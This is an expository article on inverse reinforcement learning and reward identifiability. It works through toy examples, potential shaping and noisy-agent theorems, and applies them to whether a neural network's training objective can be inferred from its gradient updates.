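# Can a training process's objective be inferred from its updates? Lessons from inverse reinforcement learning

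## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and an objective from training

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The name IRL covers both the problem and the methods for solving it (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical cases: an economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer records expert helicopter pilots. In each case, the data include situations, choices and what happened next, but not rewards.

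Training a neural network also leaves a record. At each step, a procedure changes the network's numerical parameters, usually to reduce some measure of error. An observer with the full record of these changes might hope to infer what the procedure was minimising, much as an IRL algorithm infers a reward. Whether the theorems of IRL support this inference depends on what they assume about the agent and the data.

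### Decision processes and the inverse problem

Most work on IRL uses a model of decision-making known as a Markov decision process. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set it out in the usual form. There is a set of states and a set of actions. A transition law gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action; nothing earlier in the history matters. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. Finally, a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of

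r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

An imaginary robot has two states, "corridor" and "dock", and two actions, "go" (change places) and "stay". It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and 0 for each step in the corridor, and γ is 0.9. If it stays at the dock forever, its discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the corridor, going at once is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while waiting one step first is worth only 8.1. The best policy is therefore to go from the corridor and stay at the dock. The value function gives the expected discounted future reward from each state, which under this policy is 10 at the dock and 9 in the corridor.

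Suppose an observer knows this policy, the transition law and the discount factor, but not the reward. A reward of 1 at the dock explains the policy, as does a reward of 50 at the dock, or a penalty of 1 in the corridor with nothing at the dock. Cao and colleagues mention two stranger candidates. One is a constant reward, which makes every action optimal, including the observed ones. The other rewards the agent for whatever it already does, giving 1 for "go" in the corridor, 1 for "stay" at the dock, and 0 for anything else.

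Some of these differences are harmless, since a robot with a reward of 50 at the dock behaves like one with a reward of 1 there. Others matter once the surroundings change. If an engineer crosses the wires so that the "go" signal holds the robot in place and the "stay" signal moves it, a robot that maximises time at the dock will swap its signals, while one rewarded for particular signals will sit in the corridor and send "go" indefinitely. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models, which was that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can fail under the new policy. A reward that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it where it already operates, but predicting what it will do elsewhere may require the right reward.

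The observer also assumed that the robot acts optimally. An assumption like this about how a reward leads to behaviour is called a behavioural model, and every IRL method needs one. Exact optimality is the simplest. Cao and colleagues mostly use a noisier version, in which the agent could take any action but is more likely to take those with higher value.

The inverse problem is older than reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed it for automatic controllers. He asked for all the performance indices (costs the machine should minimise) for which a given control law (in effect, the machine's policy) is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. Economists worked on related problems in the 1970s, including Sargent in a 1978 study of labour demand. Russell (1998), in *Learning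 Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning and, according to Cao and colleagues, had already noticed that it is ill-posed.

Two years later Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and offers three algorithms for choosing among them. This set is large, a problem they called "degeneracy". Their heuristic was to prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this reward efficiently, but the preference for a wide margin is the analyst's, and the agent's true reward need not maximise it.

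### Identifiability and shortage of data

A longer record of the robot's behaviour would not settle the matter, because the observer already knew the whole policy. The general point comes from econometrics, and Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, gave it the name still in use, identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. This requires that different values θ₁ ≠ θ₂ produce different probability distributions of the observations. If two values produce the same distribution, no sample of any size can distinguish them.

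Koopmans' main example is a market in which an economist sees only prices p and quantities q. Some numbers make it concrete. Let the true demand curve be q = 10 − 2p + u and the true supply curve q = 1 + p + v, where u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. Each observed pair lies on both curves at once. Koopmans then imagines a prankster who adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation. The result here is

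q = 7 − p + (2u + v)/3,

and the prankster announces it as the demand curve. It slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and every observation satisfies it. The true curve says that a price rise of 1 cuts demand by 2; the fake one says that it cuts demand by 1. A million more days of trading would fit both equally well.

An assumption from outside the data does help. Suppose that rainfall affects the supply of the crop but has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation, and the economist can recover true demand. The supply curve still can't be recovered, because a mixture of the two equations can still pass for it. If rainfall turns out not to affect supply, demand can't be recovered either. In another of Koopmans' examples, the demand equation contains this year's and last year's income, and the observations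 determine the ratio of the two income effects but not the effect of price. This is partial identifiability, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a class but don't determine which member of the class is correct.

Koopmans cleanly separated identification from statistical inference by supposing that the analyst knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which he described as "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), statistical inference deals with how to learn from data, and identification with what can be learned from them at all. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) illustrates the difference with missing observations. A bigger survey also reaches more people who don't answer, and if they differ from the rest in some unknown way, the population average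 remains uncertain however large the survey gets.

The same division applies to IRL. An observer can estimate an agent's policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state. The estimate converges on the true policy as data accumulate, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. Inferring the reward from the policy is a separate step, and further counting does not help with it. For the noisy behavioural model mentioned above, Kang states that the data determine the reward only up to a class, "regardless of how rich the data is". Rewards in the same class differ by potential shaping, an adjustment to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged.

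Prediction can succeed even when the objective cannot be identified. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies Kalman's type of system, with a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The observer sees only the steps carried out. A cost that reproduces all of them need not be the true cost, and nothing guarantees in advance how well it predicts behaviour in states the observer has not seen. The paper treats recovering the cost and predicting behaviour in new states as separate properties, because a wrong cost may still predict well. Similarly, an observer of a training process could fail to find the objective but still forecast the next thousand updates.

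### Training as a sequence of updates

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers, its parameters. Before training, someone chooses a loss, a function that takes the parameters and returns a number measuring how badly the network does on some data. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

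new θ = old θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step length.

One parameter is enough to see it work. Let a model predict y = wx, and let the data be two examples: x = 1 with y = 3, and x = 2 with y = 4. Take as the loss the average squared error,

L(w) = ½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 4)²],

whose gradient is 5w − 11. Start at w = 1. The loss is 4 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.6, so w becomes 1.6 and the loss falls to 1.3. Further steps bring w towards 2.2, where the gradient is zero and the loss is as low as it can go, at 0.4.

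Real data sets are too large to process at every step, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples. In the toy case, drawing only the first example gives a gradient of −4 and moves w to 1.4, while drawing only the second gives −8 and moves w to 1.8. The two gradients average −6, the same as the full gradient, so the individual steps scatter around the full step.

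An optimizer is the procedure that turns a loss into an update rule. Plain gradient descent is one, and others transform the gradient before applying it. Momentum methods add a decaying sum of past gradients. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, separately for each parameter. With the same loss and learning rate, Adam's first step in its standard form moves w from 1 to about 1.1 instead of 1.6, because the division cancels the gradient's size and leaves only its sign.

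For such optimizers, the parameters alone do not determine the next step. Two runs can both be at w = 1 and move differently because one has built up momentum and the other has not. The training state therefore has to include the parameters and whatever else the next update depends on, such as momentum buffers and the step count. The update rule maps the current training state to the next change in the parameters. With stochastic gradient descent, it gives a probability distribution over changes, just as a policy may give one over actions.

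*Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an observer who watches a learner without controlling it and tries to reconstruct its unknown loss over the whole parameter space. The observer uses the learner's trajectory to estimate the gradient of the loss at any point of interest, then simulates a noisy descent that follows these estimates. In the long run, the simulation visits each point α with a frequency proportional to exp(−βL(α)), where L is the loss and the observer chooses β to set the amount of noise. Taking the logarithm of the frequency and dividing by −β gives the loss, up to an added constant. However, to estimate gradients from a trajectory, the observer has to assume a behavioural model that links the learner's steps to its loss, and the reconstruction is only as accurate as that model.

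### Reward, objective and the model's own goal

People sometimes speak of what an AI system "was trained to want", and the phrase runs together a reward, an objective and a goal.

The reward belongs to the environment. For the robot it was a short table: 1 at the dock, 0 in the corridor. The objective is a function of the parameters, the one that a training process is said to minimise or maximise. Suppose that the robot's policy has a single parameter, the probability π of going when it is in the corridor, and that the robot always stays once it reaches the dock. If every run starts in the corridor, the expected discounted reward is

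J(π) = 9π / (0.1 + 0.9π),

which is about 4.7 at π = 0.1, about 8.2 at π = 0.5, and 9 at π = 1. Training that climbs this function pushes π upwards. If every run starts at the dock instead, J equals 10 whatever π is, and gradient-based training leaves π where it began. The reward table is the same in both cases and the objectives are different. So even a perfect inference of the objective need not reveal the reward behind it. Much training involves no environment and no reward in this sense: when a network learns to label photographs, there is only a loss on examples. That loss, the one written in the code, is the obvious candidate for the objective, though it takes an argument to show that the updates really minimise it.

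Any goal the trained model has is distinct from both the reward and the training objective. Suppose the only lamp in the training building hangs over the dock. A policy that steers towards the lamp and a policy that steers towards the dock earn identical rewards there. If someone moves the lamp, the two policies behave differently, although the reward and the objective are unchanged. To learn which policy the training produced, an observer would study the trained robot's actions, which is IRL in its original form, with the robot as the agent. Many trained models may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. A record of updates is evidence primarily about the objective, and also about the reward when the training is reinforcement learning.

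If we treat the training process as the agent, its state is the training state, its action is the update, and its policy is the update rule. The best possible evidence is the exact update that would follow from every training state. An observer with that evidence has no shortage of data, but still can't tell whether a change in w from 1 to 1.6 came from a learning rate of 0.1 times a gradient of 6, or from a learning rate of 0.2 applied to half the loss, which has a gradient of 3. To infer the objective, the observer has to divide every update into an objective and an optimizer that pursues it, and the question is whether there is only one way to do this.

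## Which rewards explain the same behaviour

In IRL, an agent's behaviour depends on both its reward and its behavioural model, which describes how it chooses actions given that reward, much as a training process's updates depend on both its objective and its optimizer. The identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the behavioural model and the agent's whole policy, and they describe every reward that fits that policy. How many rewards fit depends heavily on the model. For example, an agent that never errs reveals much less about its reward than one that errs at a predictable rate.

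### Exactly optimal agents

If the agent always takes a best action, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. The observer can exclude it only by assuming something about how the agent breaks ties, for instance that it takes each of several equally good actions some of the time. Under that assumption, the observer can exclude a constant reward because the robot would sometimes linger in the corridor if it had one, and it never does.

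Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards survive under this assumption about ties. Choose any function Ψ of the states to serve as a value function. A reward R fits the policy if, for every state s and action a,

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions the agent takes and strict inequality for those it avoids. The reward may depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a, and E averages over the next states that could follow.

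For the robot that gets a reward of 1 per step at the dock, Ψ is 10 at the dock and 9 in the corridor. But Ψ could also be 0 at the dock and 100 in the corridor. The reward must then be exactly 100 for going from the corridor to the dock and exactly 0 for staying at the dock. It can be anything below 10 for staying in the corridor and anything below −90 for leaving the dock. Someone who read this reward table would conclude that the robot gets no reward for being at the dock and all its reward for leaving the corridor, even though it behaves just like the original robot.

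Once Ψ is chosen, the policy fixes the reward for every action the agent takes, but only puts an upper limit on the reward for each action the agent avoids. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without the assumption about ties, an observed optimal policy doesn't even determine which other policies are optimal.

### Potential shaping

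One way of changing a reward is safe for every agent that maximises discounted reward, in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Take any function Φ of the states, called a potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extras:

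[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, and γⁿ shrinks to zero, so over an unlimited run the extra terms sum to −Φ(s₀).

The agent is in s₀ before it chooses anything, so shaping lowers the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. A policy that was better before shaping is therefore still better afterwards, by the same margin. (If a run can end, Φ must be zero in the final state, since otherwise a term would be left over in the sum.) The proof uses the discount factor but not the transition law, so the same shaping preserves these margins however the environment responds to actions.

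Suppose we shape the robot's reward with its own value function, Φ = 10 at the dock and 9 in the corridor. The shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for moving from the corridor to the dock, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 for staying at the dock. Either mistake, staying in the corridor or leaving the dock, gives −0.9. The original reward was for being at the dock, whereas the shaped one only penalises mistakes, and we can't tell from the robot's behaviour which of the two it has.

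Potential-based shaping accounts for only some of the reward changes that leave an exactly optimal agent's behaviour the same. For example, raising the penalty for lingering in the corridor from 0.9 to 50 doesn't change what the robot does, but no potential function can produce that increase without also changing other rewards.

### Noisily optimal agents

If the robot sometimes lingered, and lingered less often when lingering cost more, the observer could estimate the cost from the frequency. Cao and colleagues build their main theorem on an agent of this kind. On top of its reward, it collects a bonus for being unpredictable, so that it maximises the expected discounted sum of

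f(s, a) − λ log π(a|s).

Here f is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the agent gets a large bonus for an action it rarely takes. The agent is almost exactly optimal when λ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when λ is very large. This model is called entropy-regularised optimality because the average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice.

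Let V(s) be the largest total that the agent can expect from state s, bonuses included. The best policy turns out to be

π(a|s) = exp([f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ).

The observer knows π, λ, γ and the transition law. Taking logarithms and solving for f gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with v equal to V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues adds that v could have been anything. For every function v of the states, the reward given by this formula produces exactly the policy π, and v is its value function. No other reward produces π.

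What needs proof is that an arbitrary v really is the value function of the reward built from it. Call the true value function of that reward V, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. The probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to 1, and putting the formula for f into this condition gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

The right-hand side is an average, so it lies between exp(γ × the smallest g) and exp(γ × the largest g). Applying the equation in the state where g is smallest shows that the smallest g is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, because γ is below 1. Likewise, in the state where g is largest, g is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Therefore g = 0 everywhere, and V = v.

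Counting also gives the size of the ambiguity. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1. That leaves one free number per state, the value v(s). With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the policy leaves 1,000 of the reward's 10,000 degrees of freedom. The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. So the noisy agent's policy determines its reward up to potential shaping, a much smaller ambiguity than the exactly optimal agent's policy leaves.

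The theorem requires the agent to take every action with positive probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite reward would make this agent rule an action out. An exactly optimal agent does rule actions out, and for those actions the observer can again infer only upper limits. A similar problem arises in practice with actions that the agent takes very rarely. If an action never appears in a long record, its probability might be one in a million or one in 10³⁰. With λ = 1, the term λ log π is about −14 in the first case and −69 in the second.

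A two-state example shows how much a free number can change the rewards. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In state A, the agent goes to B with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. In B, it returns to A or stays with equal probability. Two choices of v give the following rewards.

| Action | Probability | Reward if v = 0 in both states | Reward if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, go to B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
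| In A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| In B, return to A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| In B, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.31 |

With v = 0, the agent goes to B because the reward for going is higher than the reward for staying. With v(B) = 10, the reward for going is −9.22, nearly six times as negative as the reward for staying, yet the agent still goes 80% of the time. It does so because being in B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting, so the net value of going is −0.22, as it was with v = 0. Most of B's value comes from the reward for returning to A. A round trip from A to B and back is worth about −0.85 under either reward, because the v(B) terms cancel in the telescoping sum.

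We can call these the myopic reward and the round-trip reward. An agent with the myopic reward would lose nothing by ignoring the future. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy IRL, a popular family of algorithms, in effect takes the value function v to be constant, and so tacitly assumes a short-sighted agent. A constant v is as consistent with the policy as any other, so this assumption doesn't make the algorithms wrong. But when such an algorithm returns −0.22 for going to B, we can't conclude from the policy alone that the agent likes going to B for its own sake.

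Doubling every reward doesn't change the policy of an exactly optimal agent, but it makes a noisy agent choose the better action more often. If all four myopic rewards double while λ stays at 1, the agent goes from A to B about 93% of the time instead of 80%. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the reward, but only if they know λ, because doubling the reward and λ together leaves the policy unchanged.

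### Outcomes, unreachable states and errors

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, S′, which adds another way for rewards to differ. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that "go" takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, while another gives 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping. The expected reward of "go" is 0.8 under both, so a robot that maximises expected reward will behave the same way under either. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state.

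With this addition, Skalse and colleagues can classify the common behavioural models by which changes to the reward leave the behaviour unchanged. They consider two kinds of noisy agent. An entropy-regularised agent accounts for its own future noise when it plans. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as though it would act perfectly from then on, then picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with that value. The two policies differ, but each determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, provided that the observer knows how noisy the agent is.

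All of this assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. If the data are recorded runs, the observer learns nothing about states that no run can reach, and the reward there could be anything. Skalse and colleagues call this freedom a mask. For noisy agents, the mask covers only unreachable transitions, because such an agent eventually tries everything. An exactly optimal agent may never visit states that it could easily reach. All the observer can learn about the reward in those states is that no detour through them would have been worth taking.

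Errors carry information even more clearly in human judgements. Some methods learn a reward by asking people which of two stretches of behaviour is better. If people always answer correctly, their answers give the order of the stretches but not how far apart they are. If they err in a known way, more often when the two are close, the error rate measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise, covering stretches of any length and from any starting point, determine the reward of every transition that can occur, leaving no ambiguity even from shaping. They caution that this result, like the theorems about noisy agents, depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because the observer infers the size of the reward from the pattern of mistakes.

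### Other kinds of discounting

The cancellation in the shaping proof works because each step's weight is γ times the previous step's weight. People often seem to discount differently. A common model is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to such agents.

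They first have to decide how such an agent would act, because its preferences change over time. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent joins and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and never joins. All three behave the same way under exponential discounting, which is the only kind that keeps preferences consistent over time.

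For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, the paper proves that the policy again determines the reward up to a kind of potential shaping, with one free number per state. Ordinary shaping no longer works, and its replacement has no simple formula. It has to be computed backwards from the end of the process, so the results cover only processes that must end within a fixed number of steps. The exact class of rewards for the resolute agent is still an open problem. The ambiguity therefore arises even without exponential discounting, because what an agent does depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the future.

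### Assumptions that shrink the class

An observer who knows more about the reward, or about the agent's situation, can sometimes tell these two rewards apart. A deadline can help, because on its last step the agent has no future rewards to consider. In the two-state example, an agent with the round-trip reward and one step left would go from A to B only about once in 2,000 times, because it would lose 9.22 on the move and have no time to return. An agent with the myopic reward would still go 80% of the time.

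The same idea lets the observer compute v. Suppose an agent in A goes to B with probability 0.9 on its second-to-last step and 0.8 on its last. The log odds of going to B fall from ln 9 = 2.20 to ln 4 = 1.39. The difference of 0.81 can only come from the value of spending the last step in B rather than A, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. So B is worth 0.81/0.9 = 0.90 more than A on that step. Given this difference in value, Theorem 1 gives the whole reward up to a constant.

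According to Cao and colleagues, Kim and co-authors proved in 2021 when the reward can be identified in deterministic processes, where each action leads to a single known state. The result assumes an entropy-regularised agent, a finite horizon and a reward that is the same at every step. Cao and colleagues state a generalised version, which assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting state in at most d moves. If the agent can also stay put in the starting state, d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If it cannot, it needs two cycles through the starting state whose lengths, R and R′, have no common factor, and then d + RR′ steps are enough. In their example, the agent starts in A, which leads to B or C, while B leads to A and C leads to B. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1, so seven steps are enough.

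The condition on cycles rules out periodic processes, such as one with two groups of states where every move crosses from one group to the other. In that example, adding c to the reward in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other changes the agent's total reward by an amount that its choices can't affect, so its behaviour can't reveal c. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, where the agent also needs a sufficiently varied set of actions. The reward function must also stay the same over time. If it can change from step to step, the observer can choose a new v for every step, and the deadline helps determine only the last one.

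Another helpful assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. The agent's preference between two actions then depends only on where they lead. In the example, the odds of 4 to 1 for going to B over staying in A would mean that 0.9 × [v(B) − v(A)] = ln 4, so B is worth 1.54 more than A. But in B the agent returns or stays with equal probability, which would mean that the two states are worth the same. No state-only reward can produce this policy, so the observer learns that the assumption is false. Had the agent stayed in B with probability 0.8, the equations would have been consistent, and the reward would have to be 1.54 higher in B than in A. For deterministic processes, Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant. The condition is that chains of links join all the states, where two states are linked if the agent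 could reach either of them in one move from the same state.

The theorems so far cover finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm's position and a network's parameters vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend reward identifiability to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for entropy-regularised agents with a finite horizon. They also show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. However, their measure counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it affects the fit to the data. It ignores any combination of weights that makes no difference to behaviour, so the fast rate does not help in estimating that combination.

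### When the ambiguity matters

The table collects the classes. "Noisily optimal" stands for both kinds of noisy agent except where it names one.

| Behavioural model and data | Rewards that fit equally well | What these rewards agree on in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, no assumption about ties | Every reward that makes the observed actions optimal, constant rewards included | That the observed actions are optimal |
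| Exactly optimal, takes every optimal action | For any value function Ψ: fixed rewards for the actions taken, upper limits for the rest | Which policies are optimal |
| Noisily optimal, known noise level | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisily optimal, unknown noise level | Potential shaping; redistribution; positive scaling | The ranking of all policies |
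| Noisily optimal, known noise level, seen only through its runs | Potential shaping; redistribution; anything on unreachable transitions | The ranking of all policies from the usual starting states |
| Boltzmann-style noise with non-exponential discounting, naïve or sophisticated | A matching form of shaping, one number per state | The agent's own policy |
| Entropy-regularised with a deadline, deterministic process meeting the conditions on cycles, reward on state and action | Addition of a constant | The ranking of all policies |

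Whether a class is too large depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the class gives the same answer for that purpose. For noisy agents in an unchanged environment, the ambiguity is harmless for almost every purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Rewards in the noisy agent's class differ only in these ways, so an engineer who trains a new robot on any of them, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, will get a robot that performs as well by the true reward as one trained on the true reward.

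The guarantee is weaker for exactly optimal agents. The rewards in the class share their optimal policies but usually rank other policies differently. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step at the dock, and the observer infers a reward that gives −1 for staying in the corridor, −100 for leaving the dock, and 0 otherwise. Under both rewards, it is optimal to go to the dock and stay there. But the two rewards rank the following policies in opposite orders for a robot that starts in the corridor. Under the true reward, shuttling back and forth forever is worth 4.7 and never leaving the corridor is worth 0. Under the inferred reward, shuttling is worth −474 and never leaving is worth −10. If training on the inferred reward stops short of the optimum, it could therefore produce a robot that never leaves the corridor, which is the worse of the two policies under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues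 note that practical reinforcement learning often stops short in this way.

Even the noisy agent's class of rewards is too large to predict what the agent will do once the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps "go" and "stay" in state A by crossing the wires, as the engineer did with the robot. Rewards still attach to the signals. With the myopic reward, the agent still sends "go" 80% of the time, and so mostly remains in A. With the round-trip reward, the trip to B now has a reward of −1.61, a smaller penalty than before, and the way back still has a reward of 9.31, so the agent sends "go" about three times in a million. No amount of data from before the change could have separated the two rewards. A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. If γ falls to zero, the agent with the round-trip reward almost stops going to B, while the one with the myopic reward behaves as before.

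Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are general. Their result covers any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when reward is redistributed over next states, which includes all the standard models. Under such a model, a reward that explains the observed behaviour may give the wrong optimal policies after any change in the transition law, however small. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, except in processes where the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. After either kind of change, two rewards that explain the same behaviour can be as far apart as 1, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 1 is the greatest distance possible.

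The slippery corridor shows how a tiny change can do this much damage. When the chance of reaching the dock is 0.80, a reward of about 2,017 for arriving and −8,063 for slipping averages 0.8, the same as a plain reward of 1 for arriving. When the chance falls to 0.79, the average drops to −100. The theorem covers all rewards, including ones as extreme as this. An observer with good reason to think that the rewards lie between −10 and 10 is much better off, because the same change in the floor could then shift the expected reward of "go" by at most 0.2. But that limit on the rewards comes from outside the data, like the rainfall in Koopmans' market.

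Limiting the size of the rewards also helps little with the crossed wires, because every reward in the table is already between −10 and 10. The observer needs different evidence there, such as the same agent's policies under two different transition laws or discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that if these differ sufficiently and the reward stays the same, the two policies together usually identify the reward up to a constant.

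## The training process treated as an optimal agent

The theorems about rewards apply to anything that has states, actions, a transition law and a policy. For a training process, the state is the training state (with plain gradient descent, just the parameters θ), the action is the update Δ and the policy is the update rule. The transition law is addition:

θ′ = θ + Δ.

The reward is an unknown function of θ and Δ, and the hope is that the objective can be read off from it.

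Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, used nearly the same translation, but to design better optimizers by reinforcement learning. They described running an optimizer as carrying out a fixed policy whose actions are step vectors. A small neural network trained this way beat gradient descent and momentum at almost every iteration on a simple classification problem. Their state consisted of the current position, recent gradients and changes in the loss. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017) points out that the transition law then encodes the local geometry of the loss, because it has to give the next gradient. This isn't a problem for a designer who knows the loss, but the IRL theorems require the observer to know the transition law, which here would contain what the observer is trying to infer. Keeping gradients out of the state avoids the problem.

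The transition law, θ′ = θ + Δ, is also unusually convenient. The observer doesn't have to estimate it, and all the randomness is in the policy. Since θ and Δ determine the next state, a reward such as L(θ) − L(θ′) is a function of state and action, and it can't be redistributed across several possible next states. But a training run almost never returns to the same parameters, so the observer can't estimate the policy by counting how often each update follows a given θ. The calculations below assume that the observer knows the update rule.

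Sexton and Ren (2016), in *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations*, studied the reverse problem, where the objective is known and the search method is not. They modelled people's attempts at a driving game as Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the point with the highest expected improvement. Their method estimates the settings of this search from the points tried and their scores. In simulations on a 30-dimensional test function, it identified the true settings, usually after one or two steps, unless the search was close to random. It is therefore possible to infer a good deal about an optimizer from a record of its search, but here the record included the value of the objective at every point.

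### Leaving out the momentum buffer

The translation fails if the state omits something that the next update depends on, such as a momentum buffer. The one-parameter model from earlier has a loss L(w) with gradient 5w − 11 and a minimum at w = 2.2. Suppose it is trained with a momentum method that keeps a buffer m. Each step replaces m with 0.9m plus the current gradient, then subtracts 0.1 times the new m from w. Starting from w = 1 and m = 0, w goes to 1.6, 2.44, 3.08 and 3.21, then back to 2.83 and 2.17.

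Suppose an observer records only w and looks at the updates made at w = 2.2 over many runs. The gradient there is zero, so the next update is +0.45 if the buffer holds −5 and −0.45 if it holds +5. If the two cases are equally common, the observer will conclude that the policy moves up or down with equal probability and never stays at 2.2. Under the noisy model of behaviour, the two moves must then be worth the same to the agent, and staying must be worth much less. The observer therefore infers an aversion to the point where the loss is lowest, even though the optimizer is deterministic.

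Adding the momentum buffer to the state fixes this. Li and Malik write the momentum step as a weighted sum of all past gradients, and the buffer summarises that history. An observer who knows the learning rate can work out the buffer's contents from the previous update. Li and Malik's own state keeps a record of the last 25 steps. In the search that Sexton and Ren model, each new point depends on all the earlier points and their scores, so the state would have to contain the whole history.

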